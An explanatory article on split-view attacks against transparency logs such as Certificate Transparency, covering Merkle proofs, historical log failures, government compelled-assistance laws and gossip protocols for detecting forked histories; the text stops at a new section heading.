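# Split-view attacks on transparency logs and the witnesses meant to prevent them

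## What a transparency log is and how it can show two histories

A transparency log is a public list of approvals to which entries are added but never removed. An authority that others rely on, such as a company that vouches for websites or a publisher of software updates, records each thing it approves, and outsiders read the list to catch approvals it should not have given. The list's operator also supplies short mathematical proofs that let a reader check that an entry is present, and that every old entry is still there, without downloading the whole list or taking the operator's word for it.

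The proofs show that what a reader sees today is consistent with what the same reader saw before, but not that it matches what other readers see. An operator can therefore keep two lists, each internally consistent, and show one to a chosen victim and the other to everyone else. Security researchers call this a split-view attack, also known as equivocation, forking or a partition attack. The victim accepts a false approval because it is supposedly public, but the public never sees it.

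transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a post by engineers who build such logs, breaks the promise of a log into three properties: the list is verifiable, append-only and globally consistent, which means that everyone everywhere sees the same entries. A careful reader working alone can check that the list is verifiable and append-only. Nobody can check global consistency alone. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, state the reason flatly: if a client talks to nobody except the server, the server can always keep a separate log for that client and run it honestly.

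### Who writes to the log and who reads it

Certificate Transparency was the first large deployment of transparency logs, and much of the vocabulary comes from it. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Hundreds of organisations called certificate authorities can sign these files, and a browser accepts a certificate for any site from any of them. A single hacked or careless authority can therefore sign a certificate for an impostor, and the site's real owner used to have no dependable way of finding out. Google proposed that authorities log their certificates in public, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, issued the first version of the protocol in June 2013.

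Logging is now close to compulsory. DigiCert, a certificate authority, told its customers that Chrome's rules require authorities to log all their website certificates by June 15, 2026. Let's Encrypt, one of hundreds of authorities, issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013, according to Aas (2025) in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*.

A certificate authority submits a certificate to one or more logs, and each log's operator appends it. Monitors read every entry to look for bad ones, sometimes for customers who want to know about any certificate issued in their name. This is a lot of work, and the monitoring company SSLMate keeps a 51-terabyte database with the contents of every Certificate Transparency log, according to *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*, a post by its owner.

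The client is the browser, app or device that decides whether to accept something because it is in the log. It cannot do a monitor's job because it has no room for 51 terabytes and no record of which certificates a bank really ordered. It relies on somebody who does know to see a wrong certificate on the public list and complain. This works only if the client and the monitor are looking at the same list.

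### How a long list becomes one hash

The proofs depend on a hash function, a procedure that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output, and finding one for SHA-256 by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

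A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the hashes of many entries into one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the revised standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the leaves of the tree as the hashes of the individual entries. The computer joins neighbouring leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the list splits at the largest power of two below its length, so five entries make a full tree of four with one entry beside it. Before hashing, the computer puts a 0 byte in front of an entry and a 1 byte in front of a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

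Changing any entry changes the root. Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016) formally proved in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* that anyone who can produce two different lists with the same root can, with a modest amount of extra hashing, find a collision in the hash function. As long as finding such collisions is infeasible, a root identifies a single list.

### Checkpoints and the two kinds of proof

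A checkpoint is the log's signed statement of its size and root hash. Certificate Transparency's version, called a signed tree head, also includes the time. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a specification used by several logs outside the certificate world, defines a short, readable format. Its sample gives the log's name (example.com/behind-the-sofa), the number of entries (20852163) and the root hash on separate lines, followed by a signature. The specification says a log must never sign a checkpoint that is inconsistent with one it signed before, but the signing software does not enforce this.

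An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log that a checkpoint describes. It lists the hashes the client still needs to compute the root from the entry, one for each level of the tree. The client hashes the entry, joins the result with the first hash in the proof, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. The final result must match the root in the checkpoint. Each added level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so proofs stay short as the log grows. A proof needs about 20 hashes (640 bytes) in a log of a million entries, and at most 28 hashes (896 bytes) in a Let's Encrypt log that finished at 144,660,325 entries.

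A consistency proof shows that a later checkpoint only adds entries to an earlier one. It is also a short list of hashes, at most one longer than the longest inclusion proof, and the client uses it to rebuild both the old root and the new one. A monitor that keeps every entry needs neither proof, since it can rebuild the tree and compare roots directly.

### Five entries and two histories

For example, a log has four public entries with leaf hashes h1 to h4, and H(x, y) is the hash of a pair. The operator computes A = H(h1, h2) and B = H(h3, h4), then the root R = H(A, B), and signs a checkpoint for size 4 with root R. Everyone has this checkpoint, including the future victim.

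The operator now creates two versions of the fifth entry. It gives the public P, an ordinary certificate, and gives the victim V, a false certificate for the victim's bank. If p and v are the leaf hashes of P and V, the public root at size 5 is H(R, p) and the victim's root is H(R, v). The operator signs both roots. From then on, either side may request any proof.

| Request | Answer to the public | Answer to the victim |
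|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint for size 5 | signed root H(R, p) | signed root H(R, v) |
| Consistency proof, size 4 to size 5 | p | v |
| Inclusion proof for the fifth entry | R | R |
| Inclusion proof for the third entry | h4, A, p | h4, A, v |
| All entries | the first four and P | the first four and V |

All of these answers pass the victim's checks because the hashes are computed correctly. To check consistency, the victim takes the R it already has and the v it has just received, computes H(R, v), and gets the signed root. To check that the false certificate is in the log, it hashes V, combines the result with R, and gets the same root. For the third entry, it hashes h3 with h4 to get B, A with B to get R, and R with v to get the root again. Even if the victim downloaded the whole list and rebuilt the tree, it would find V in fifth place, as expected.

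Once the public log adds a sixth entry, the operator can't move the victim back onto the public list without finding a hash collision. Suppose the new entry Q has leaf hash q, so that the public root becomes H(R, H(p, q)). The victim holds a checkpoint with root H(R, v) and asks for a consistency proof from size 5 to size 6. That proof consists of three hashes x, y and z, and the victim's software accepts it only if H(z, x) equals the old root and H(z, H(x, y)) equals the new one. Without a collision, the first check requires x to be v and the second requires x to be p, which is impossible because p and v are the hashes of two different certificates. Dowling and colleagues proved that, for logs of every size, a valid consistency proof between two lists yields a collision if the older list isn't the beginning of the newer one.

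The split is therefore permanent. The operator has to keep sending the victim a private continuation of the false list, or make sure that the victim never asks again. Maintaining the private list takes almost no work. It can copy every later public entry, so that the lists differ only in the fifth entry and the trees differ only in the hashes from that entry up to the root. In a log of a million entries, that is 21 hashes out of about two million. The hard part is keeping every public checkpoint from reaching the victim by another route, because a single one is enough to expose the fork.

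All this constrains the operator only if the client stores checkpoints. Otherwise the client has nothing to compare a new checkpoint with, so the operator can show it the false list on Monday and the public one on Tuesday.

An operator can also deceive many people at once. *Gyokuro* (2026), a paper on private lookups in such logs, gives an example in which the operator shows every client a copy that contains the false certificate and every monitor a copy without it. The operator may be able to tell clients from monitors easily, because monitors fetch all entries while a client would ask for a proof about one, as Treitz (2026) points out in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, a formal analysis of who can detect whose misbehavior in the certificate system.

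### Who can mount the attack

The attacker could be the log's operator, a thief who has copied its signing key, or a state that coerces the operator. Each needs the key and control over what the victim receives, and each succeeds only if the people who could compare their views of the log don't do so. Each also needs a useful false entry to log, such as a fraudulent certificate for a bank. A log signs checkpoints but cannot issue certificates by itself, so the attacker must also have the help of a corrupt certificate authority, have hacked one, or be one.

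The operator already has nearly everything it needs for a split-view attack. It holds the signing key, and the victim gets checkpoints and proofs from its servers. It still has to recognise the victim, by account, network address or pattern of requests, and keep its own staff quiet.

Someone who steals a log's signing key doesn't control its servers, which continue to answer truthfully. The thief must therefore either intercept the victim's network connection or deliver the forged checkpoint and proof together with the false object, as an attacker could do with a software update. The thief also needs the victim to avoid the real servers afterward. In Certificate Transparency, a client requests a consistency proof by naming two sizes, so a victim with a forged checkpoint for size 5 would receive a proof from the real log at size 5, and the check would fail immediately. At first, the operator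 won't raise an alarm because it doesn't know that the key has leaked.

If its law allows, a state can order a log's operator to sign a second history and keep the order secret. The state may also control the network through which the victim connects, which a thief who had stolen only the signing key would not. transparency.dev lists coercion of the people who run such systems as one of the risks that a distributed set of witnesses (third parties that countersign checkpoints) would reduce.

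An operator can hide a split view most easily when it also carries the messages between the users it is deceiving. In a messaging service, the log lists users' encryption keys, and two users who want to compare their views of the log would naturally do so in the app. *Fortress* (2026), a paper on such logs, notes that these messages pass through the server being audited, which can alter them.

### What evidence the attack leaves

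If a log signs two checkpoints with the same size but different roots, anyone who has both checkpoints and the log's public key can verify that it misbehaved. The check takes a few milliseconds and doesn't require the log's entries, a trusted expert or an account of how the checkpoints came to light. Certificate Transparency's explainer, *Verifiable data structures*, gives this as one of two reasons for signing roots, because the signature commits the log to each root and makes misbehaviour undeniable.

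Proving a split view takes another step when the two checkpoints are for different sizes. A victim's checkpoint for size 5 and a public one for size 6 would have different roots even in an honest log, because the log grows. Someone with the public entries has to compute the public root for size 5 and use a consistency proof to show that the size-6 checkpoint extends it. Because the victim's checkpoint has a different root for size 5, this proves that the log signed two incompatible histories. The method works only while a monitor still has the entries and the victim's device still has its checkpoint.

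Two conflicting signed checkpoints prove that the log's key signed both histories, but not who used the key. An operator caught this way can say that a thief signed one of them, and may be right. The log is useless either way, but this excuse weakens the threat of disgrace that is supposed to keep operators honest.

A log's refusal to answer does not prove misbehaviour. Suppose the victim, after a change of network, sends its checkpoint to the log and asks for a consistency proof that the operator cannot supply, and the operator returns an error. Under the Certificate Transparency standard, clients should treat the error codes 500 and 503 as temporary faults and may try again later. Laurie and colleagues also note that an honest log can give odd answers because a large log runs on several machines that are never perfectly synchronised, so one of them may not have the newest checkpoint yet.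 They do write that a monitor should regard entries that stay unavailable for an extended period as misbehaviour, but the monitor's only evidence is its own report. A failed check may also not be the log's fault. Treitz notes that an attacker on the network could replay an old message from an honest log and make it look guilty, unless the client has a secure connection to that log.

So an operator under suspicion does best to stop responding. Even checkpoints that would prove a split view reveal nothing until someone compares them, and one is on the victim's device while the other is public. Gossip is the general name for schemes in which parties exchange checkpoints so that they can be compared.

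### Bad entries in the open and promises never kept

People often lump the split view together with two other failures. The simplest of the three is a bad entry that everyone can see. An authority issues a false certificate and the log records it. The log has worked correctly, but the certificate can do harm until somebody monitoring the log notices it. In September 2015, for example, Google employees found certificates for Google's own subdomains that nobody at Google had requested, three days after a Symantec subsidiary had issued them.

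The other failure is that a log never adds a certificate it has promised to include. This can happen because of a design choice in Certificate Transparency. Website owners want their certificates at once, but adding an entry to a huge tree takes time. The first version of the protocol therefore lets a log respond to a submission with a signed certificate timestamp, which is a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, by convention 24 hours. The authority normally embeds the promise in the certificate, and the browser checks the promise. Even if the log is honest, a false certificate can be in use before it is open to audit. Laurie and colleagues put the longest such delay at twice the period, or 48 hours, because the log may also serve a checkpoint as old as that period.

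A dishonest operator can sign a promise to log a certificate, which the victim's browser accepts, and then never add the certificate to any tree. Treitz calls this the omission attack. It takes less work than a split view because the operator has no second history to maintain. The evidence it leaves is also different. It consists of a signed promise whose deadline has passed, a later checkpoint, and the list behind that checkpoint, which lacks the certificate. Monitors cannot detect the attack from the log alone, so someone has to bring them the promise.

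A late entry is weak evidence of malice, though. Aas reports that important logs have missed the 24-hour deadline several times. Newer logs prevent these accidental delays by adding the certificate to the tree before sending the signed timestamp, but a dishonest operator can still sign a timestamp for a certificate that it never adds.

Of the two attacks, omission is the one a browser user should worry about at present, on the evidence in Treitz. None of the browsers whose behaviour Treitz could establish (Chrome, Firefox and Safari) checks inclusion itself. Asking a log for a proof about a certificate takes time and reveals to the log which site the user is visiting. Browsers instead require promises from at least two different logs, out of a pool of seven or eight operators, so an attacker needs the keys of two of them and a false certificate. Chrome also checks afterwards, using a random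 sample of promises that some users have opted in to sending to Google, which looks for the certificates in the logs. If the sample covers a share s of certificates, the probability of catching at least one of n false certificates shown to these users is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s were one in a thousand, for example, that probability would be about 9.5 per cent for a hundred false certificates and 0.1 per cent for a single one, so sampling deters attacks on many users far more than it protects a single targeted user.

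If browsers started checking inclusion, a log's promise to include a certificate would no longer be enough, and the attacker would need a split view, which would still work. Using a computer-checked model, Treitz found that a log can defeat clients' inclusion checks by showing different trees to different parties, and that plain Certificate Transparency can identify the authority responsible for a false certificate only if the logs are honest. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge in the standard's introduction that because a log can show inconsistent views, "it is necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party."

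## Known failures and government orders, 2011 to 2026

Public logging of certificates exists largely because of a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in the summer of 2011. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT's investigation, reconstructs what happened. An intruder got through the outer edge of DigiNotar's network on June 17, reached the certificate-signing servers on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it knew about. By the end of the month it believed the matter was closed.

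DigiNotar had missed a false certificate that was valid for every Google subdomain. Attackers used it for weeks to impersonate Google to people in Iran, until somebody published its contents on August 28, 2011. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys Google used for its own sites, so it warned an Iranian user about the certificate, and the user asked about it on a Google help forum. Few other sites had that protection. The investigators counted 298,140 IP addresses that had encountered the certificate, 95 per cent of them in Iran, though they call this a very rough guide to the number of people.

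DigiNotar could not determine which certificates it had signed. The intruder had full control of all eight signing servers, which also stored the log files, and had tampered with their records. Fox-IT found 531 false certificates, along with serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's records, and concluded that a clean log file could not rule out misuse. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* (Zeltser, 2026) traces Google's proposal of Certificate Transparency the following year to this breach.

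The DigiNotar attackers already had much of what a split view requires. They held a false certificate and could redirect a large population's traffic, probably by feeding false answers to the servers that translate site names into addresses. The attack was not a split view, because DigiNotar kept no public log.

### Logs that contradicted themselves by accident

Once certificate authorities began to log certificates, a new kind of failure appeared: a log signed a checkpoint that contradicted its own entries or its other checkpoints. The clearest example came from a single wrong bit in Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. On June 30, 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that didn't match the one DigiCert had signed for that size. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes the investigation. Andrew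 Ayer, who runs the monitor, reported the mismatch the next morning, and Google's Chrome team said it had seen problems too. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. He hashed that certificate, flipped each bit of the hash in turn, and found that changing the last bit of the first byte produced a hash that fit the tree.

On the mailing list, Ayer attributed this to a cosmic ray or a similar hardware fault. DigiCert could not repair the log. Finding a certificate that hashes to the wrong value is infeasible with SHA-256, and signing a corrected root for a size DigiCert had already signed would have looked exactly like an attack. So the log stopped taking entries and browsers retired it. Another flipped bit ended a second DigiCert log, Nessie 2024, in May 2023.

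Unlike Yeti 2022, which showed everyone the same damaged history, Izenpe, a certificate authority in the Basque Country, had two histories under one key because it used the same key for its public log and a test log. Graham Edgecombe noticed this in May 2016 and tested it by submitting a certificate to the test log. He got back a signed promise that Chrome's software would accept as coming from the real log. Edgecombe (2016) reported in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key* that the certificate still wasn't in the real log more than 24 hours later. Izenpe replied that it had set up the test log for customers and had been wrong to reuse the key, and that only one certificate request from a publicly trusted authority was affected.

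Chrome removed the log anyway, effective May 30. In Chrome's notice, *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, Sleevi (2016) gave the reason as "two conflicting views of the Merkle Tree". Nobody suggested that Izenpe meant harm. Ayer, who had independently confirmed the finding, argued in the same discussion that intent couldn't matter, because if an operator could be excused by saying that one of two conflicting checkpoints came from another log, conflicting checkpoints would prove nothing.

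The 2017 removal came closest to a split-view attack, since one production log gave different histories to different monitors. Venafi, a security company, kept its log's backups on Amazon's storage service, which failed on February 28. The log's server then shut down, and its replacement started from an old backup. At 22:23 GMT the replacement published a checkpoint for 90,161 entries, although Venafi had already signed one for 90,167 that evening. The entries after about the first 90,155 were also in a different order. Venafi noticed within two minutes, stopped the server and restored the correct history.

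Nine monitors, including Ayer's, received the wrong checkpoint from Venafi's log. Ayer's report, *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017), reached the public mailing list less than two hours later, with both signed checkpoints and the failed consistency proof attached. Google's two monitors missed the episode because each happened to request checkpoints just before and just after the two minutes in which the log served the wrong one.

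People who agreed on the facts disagreed on the remedy. Ben Laurie, a co-author of the Certificate Transparency standard, wanted to keep the log. Every certificate in the wrong history was also in the right one, only in a different position, so Laurie thought the log had met the intent of the system, if not the letter, and that software could be changed to ignore one bad checkpoint. Ayer answered that a malicious log could hide a false certificate from monitors, get caught, and defend itself with the same argument, claiming an operational mistake. Ayer wrote that Venafi's conduct was "indistinguishable" from that of a malicious log. The wrong checkpoint also caused a practical problem for monitors. A monitor that had stored it would now reject every new entry, and one that checked nothing would have silently skipped several certificates. On March 13, while the matter was still open, Venafi's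 log briefly published a checkpoint for an empty list. Chrome then dropped the log.

Later faults have mostly been losses or garbled records. Let's Encrypt's Oak 2022 log served a few entries with timestamps days or weeks late after a database migration (Gable, 2022, *Oak 2022*). DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log appeared to have lost entries when its database was overloaded in March 2025, and Blevins (2025, *DigiCert working to address log issues*) recommended retiring it. Cloudflare withdrew its application for a new set of logs in July 2025 after finding that one was missing data (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*).

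### Why no known attack is weak evidence

Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate split view of a transparency log. All the contradictions above look like accidents, and the log operators explained them in enough detail for outsiders to check much of each explanation.

Independent monitors found a single wrong bit among 65 million entries and a false history that lasted two minutes, so they would probably detect a fork within a day if a careless operator let it reach them.

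A competent attacker would send the fork only to the victim, so monitors would not see it. The conflicting checkpoint would be on a device whose owner has no reason to look for it, if the device stored it at all. On the web, attackers have also had little need for a split view, since the omission attack is easier. Suppose, for illustration, that each targeted attack had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that none of ten attacks became public would be about 60 per cent (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If browsers never make the comparison that would reveal an attack, the true chance of one becoming public may be much lower than 5 per cent.

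In 2020 attackers broke into servers belonging to one of DigiCert's logs and exposed its private key, and the browsers retired the log. No one has publicly reported a forged history signed with that key, but for the reasons just given, this is weak evidence that none exists.

### One authority and two logs

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) argue in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that, to deceive a Certificate Transparency client, an attacker must steal the keys of, or coerce signatures from, any one certificate authority and any two logs. This follows from the browsers' requirement for promises from two logs, so it holds only as long as browsers keep that requirement.

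That figure was slightly too low for Chrome at the time. Chrome then required one promise from a log run by Google and one from a log run by someone else, so an attacker couldn't use just any two logs. Chrome has since dropped the Google requirement and now requires logs with different operators. DigiCert and Let's Encrypt each run both a certificate authority and logs, so two organisations can now supply all three signatures. Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert and Let's Encrypt are all American, so the US government has legal reach over several suitable pairs.

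A stolen key from a retired log makes an attack easier still. Ayer explains that browsers require at least one promise from a log they currently approve, but accept the others from logs they approved when the promise was made. A thief can use the retired log's key to sign a backdated promise, and then needs only one working log for as long as a certificate with that date would still be valid. Ayer isn't troubled by this, because the rule about extra promises exists to keep certificates working when a log fails, and only the currently approved log is meant to guarantee that the certificate is public.

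An attacker can sometimes obtain a certificate authority's signing keys without breaking into the authority. In October 2026, a researcher revealed that anyone could work out eight signing keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority. The keys belonged to intermediate certificates, which can sign other certificates. A faulty script had weakened the keys when eMudhra generated them 18 months earlier. Google and Mozilla blocked the certificates within hours. Zeltser reports that Chrome users had been safe in the meantime, since none of eMudhra's affected certificates had appeared in the logs and Chrome rejects certificates without proof of logging. That reasoning is sound if the logs were honest, but if an attacker had also held log keys, the absence of certificates from the logs would not have shown that users were safe.

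Syta and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the victim's internet access can block every honest log server and so avoid detection for as long as the victim stays on that network. The attackers in Iran in 2011 may have been able to do much of this. A government that can also give orders to log operators wouldn't need to steal keys.

### The American order of 2016

No government is publicly known to have ordered a log operator to sign a second, conflicting version of its log. Whether existing legal powers would allow such an order has to be inferred from orders about other things.

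On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone. It had belonged to one of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino the previous December. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions, in this case a search warrant. An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. The order required Apple to write a version without the limits on guessing passcodes, sign it, and tie it to that one phone.

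The 2016 order to Apple resembles a demand for a false log entry, because the court wanted a genuine signature on software made for a single target. If a judge can require that, requiring a log to sign a second checkpoint is not obviously a bigger demand. The Justice Department pursued the Apple order in public, and the All Writs Act has no secrecy clause, though a judge can seal an order. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a court that sits in secret can direct a company to give technical assistance in a way that protects the secrecy of the surveillance. Whether that assistance can include signing a false statement is not publicly settled. An American court can command only those within its jurisdiction, which would include a foreign company with enough business in the United States but not a volunteer running a log in Sweden.

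Apple refused, arguing that the Act gave the court no such power and that forcing a company to write code compels speech. Days later, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn turned down a similar request about another iPhone. The Justice Department withdrew the California case on March 28, after an outside party found a way into the phone, so no higher court decided the question.

A 2013 case went further in practice. A federal court ordered Lavabit, a small email provider that Edward Snowden had used, to hand over the private key that protected all its users' connections, and barred its owner from talking about the order. The owner eventually surrendered the key and closed the service. For a log, surrendering its signing key would be worse than an order to sign, because the state could then write the second history itself without the operator knowing what it contained.

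### Australia's law of 2018

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, passed in December 2018, created voluntary requests for help and two kinds of compulsory notice. One requires a company to use an ability it already has, and the other requires it to build a new one. A log operator can already sign checkpoints, so the first kind might be enough to compel a split view.

The Act is unclear on whether a notice could demand a false history. It forbids notices that would make a company build a "systemic weakness", but a weakness introduced selectively against technology connected with a particular person doesn't count as systemic, provided it doesn't endanger other people's information. A fork shown to one suspect fits that exception fairly well. However, the Act's list of things a company may have to do includes concealing covert operations, and this item excludes making false or misleading statements.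 A checkpoint for a second history is a false statement by any ordinary reading, though lawyers could still argue that the demand falls under another item, such as changing the characteristics of a service.

The Act makes unauthorised disclosure of a notice a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. It applies to any provider of an electronic service with even one user in Australia, wherever the provider is based. In penalty proceedings, a company can defend itself by showing that complying in another country would have broken that country's law.

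Technology companies opposed the bill, and in 2020 Australia's independent monitor of national security law recommended that an independent body approve compulsory notices. The government's public reports for the first years list voluntary requests from police forces and no compulsory notices, but those figures leave out the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO.

### Britain's notice to Apple

Only the British power has a public test case. Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, with a judicial commissioner's approval. The notice requires the company to remain able to help with surveillance warrants, and can require it to remove encryption that it applied itself.

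The section doesn't mention signing false statements, and it applies only to postal and telecommunications operators. It would be an awkward fit for a public list of certificates but a much better one for a messaging service's list of its users' keys. If a notice required such a service to be able to deliver readable messages, the simplest way to comply might be to add an extra key to the suspect's entry and show that version of the list only to people writing to the suspect, which would be a split view.

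Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* bars the recipient of a notice and its staff from disclosing the notice's existence or contents to anyone without the home secretary's permission. A notice can go to companies abroad and require action there, but a British court can enforce it abroad only if it relates to intercepting communications or obtaining data about them, not if it supports hacking warrants. The home secretary enforces these duties by asking a court for an injunction.

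On February 7, 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice about iCloud, its online storage service. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read what it stores. Later that month, Apple withdrew the feature from British users instead of weakening it. It also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance powers. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a separate claim that the group brought with Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, and two individuals.

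The British government wanted even the existence of Apple's case kept secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025 and named the parties, according to its judgment of November 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, which Privacy International describes as aimed at "British users". The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

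The secrecy rule limited what Apple could tell the US government. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress said Britain had allowed Apple to brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff but had forbidden it to go into detail with Congress.

In its November ruling, the tribunal confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). Officials had declined to confirm the notice for almost two years.

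The leak of the notice to Apple is weak evidence that other secret orders would leak. Apple is one of the world's largest companies, and it responded by removing a feature, which millions of people could see. An order to a log operator with a handful of staff would change nothing that the public could see, and an operator that wanted to resist as Apple did would have to shut down its log. No one outside government knows how many notices never reached the press. The tribunal has yet to decide whether the notice to Apple was lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

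## Gossip between clients, 2013 to 2020

Certificate Transparency's designers expected browsers to catch split views by comparing what they had seen. In *Certificate Transparency*, the first version of the standard, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) asked all clients to gossip by exchanging at least their checkpoints, and left the method to a separate document. In principle this is enough, since a victim who receives one checkpoint from the public view can detect the fork.

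Getting checkpoints from one browser to another was difficult because browsers communicate with websites rather than with each other, and anything a browser sends to a website or a log can help that party track the user. Over the next few years, several groups each proposed a different party to carry checkpoints between browsers.

### Websites as couriers

In 2015, Chuat, Szalachowski and three colleagues, including Ben Laurie and Eran Messeri of Google, published what they believed were the first gossip protocols for certificate logs. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* describes two protocols that use websites as relays.

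In the simpler protocol, every browser and every participating web server stores only the largest checkpoint it has seen. The browser attaches its checkpoint to an ordinary page request, and the server attaches its own to the reply. Each side then compares the two. If the sizes are equal, the roots must match. If the sizes differ, each side asks the log for a consistency proof and keeps the larger checkpoint. Each side can safely discard the smaller one, because any fork that contradicts it also contradicts a larger checkpoint that provably extends it.

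These requests for proofs burden the log, and an attacker watching users' connections could use them to identify who gossips and attack only those who don't. In the second protocol, a message therefore contains two checkpoints and the consistency proof that links them. The web server stores these messages by log size and picks one that matches the browser's checkpoint, so the browser usually gets its proof without contacting the log. Sending both checkpoints also helps assign blame, because proofs are unsigned and a bad one could come from either the web server or the log, but only someone with the log's key could have signed two contradictory checkpoints.

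A victim with a forked checkpoint exposes the attack on the first visit to an honest participating site. If the victim's checkpoint and the site's have the same tree size, together they prove the fork, and the browser sends them to a monitor and to every site it visits. If the sizes differ, the log cannot produce a valid consistency proof, so the browser can only send out a warning. Anyone who receives the warning has to query the log and confirm the problem before passing it on. When a government forks the log for a whole country, one traveller whose laptop connects to a participating site abroad may be enough to expose the attack.

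Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries to see how far checkpoints would spread. They estimated connections per user from a 24-hour traffic record from Switzerland's academic network that contained more than 74 million encrypted connections. For each country they took the 100 most popular sites. Of the 5,107 servers they scanned, only 287 sent every visitor to an encrypted connection in 2014, and those 287 gossiped in the simulation. One in a thousand browsers, or 2,462,216, took part, and the log signed a new checkpoint every two hours.

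With the first protocol, 74 per cent of the participating browsers held a checkpoint from the last 24 hours, and with the second, 70 per cent did. Without gossip, the figure was under 22 per cent if browsers contacted the log only about certificates they hadn't seen before. The first protocol caused 602,263 extra requests to the log every two hours, equal to 8.58 per cent of the browsers' encrypted connections, while the second caused about 408, or 0.0058 per cent. Even when google.com was the only site that gossiped, the second protocol gave 64 per cent of browsers a recent checkpoint.

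The simulation had no attacker, so these figures measure how fast recent checkpoints spread, not how often attacks would be detected. The google.com result also offers limited reassurance. The attackers in Iran in 2011 were impersonating Google, so a browser that gossiped only with google.com would have been gossiping with them.

### The standard that expired

The 2013 standard had left gossip to a separate, later document. That document began as *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg and Gillmor, 2015), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that described two ways of gossiping. Its last version (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) described three. These methods rely on auditors, which here means anyone who checks that logs work correctly.

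The first channel, SCT Feedback, carries certificates. A browser stores each certificate it receives, along with the logs' signed promises to include it, and sends them back to the site on later visits. The site passes them to auditors, who ask the log for an inclusion proof. This catches both split views and promises that the log never kept. Browsers send the same material repeatedly because a site may be an impostor on one visit and genuine on the next. If an attacker impersonates a bank, the real bank receives the false certificate when the browser visits after the attack, and learns that it was the target. The user loses little privacy, since the site already knows about the visit.

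The second, STH Pollination, shares only checkpoints. Websites act as pools where a browser drops off checkpoints it has seen and picks up others to take to the next site. Auditors also collect checkpoints from the pools, ask the log to prove that these are consistent with its newest checkpoint, and add that newest checkpoint to the pools. This catches a split view even if only a minority of sites take part, but it doesn't identify the false certificate or the victim. It also protects a browser fully only if the browser fetches an inclusion proof for each certificate. To avoid telling the log which sites the user visits, the browser would have to fetch these proofs through an intermediary, such as the servers that already look up site names for it.

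In the third and simplest channel, the browser sends everything to one auditor that the user trusts with their browsing history, such as an employer or a company whose service the user is already logged in to. Nordberg and colleagues expected few people to choose this.

"Gossiping in CT" proposes SCT Feedback, STH Pollination and trusted auditors together because each leaves people exposed on its own. A site that doesn't install SCT Feedback may never learn that somebody attacked its visitors. A user who declines to fetch proofs gets little from STH Pollination, and most users would never pick a trusted auditor.

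A log could hide a split view by returning errors to requests that would expose it. If a browser repeatedly fails to get proof that a checkpoint is consistent with a newer one, the draft lets it send the older checkpoint to an "Auditor of Last Resort", whose address comes with the browser. The browser may not send certificates this way, because they would reveal which sites the user had visited.

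The *AD Review*, by one of the IETF's area directors, described a browser that visits a site from one place and, when it starts up in another, sends its feedback without a new visit. That would link the two places to one user, and the final version forbids such background sending. The reviewer also found a claim about the "greatest chance" of detecting an attack not very encouraging and asked for a number, according to a later message in that exchange. The final version keeps the phrase but gives no number.

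The working group submitted *Gossiping in CT* for publication as an experimental standard, but the draft expired in July 2018 and the IETF now lists it as dead. The IETF has since closed the group. Google had written some code in *package gossip* for checkpoint pools and for a smaller scheme that hides checkpoints inside certificates, but hardly anybody ran either.

### Routers that read checkpoints in passing

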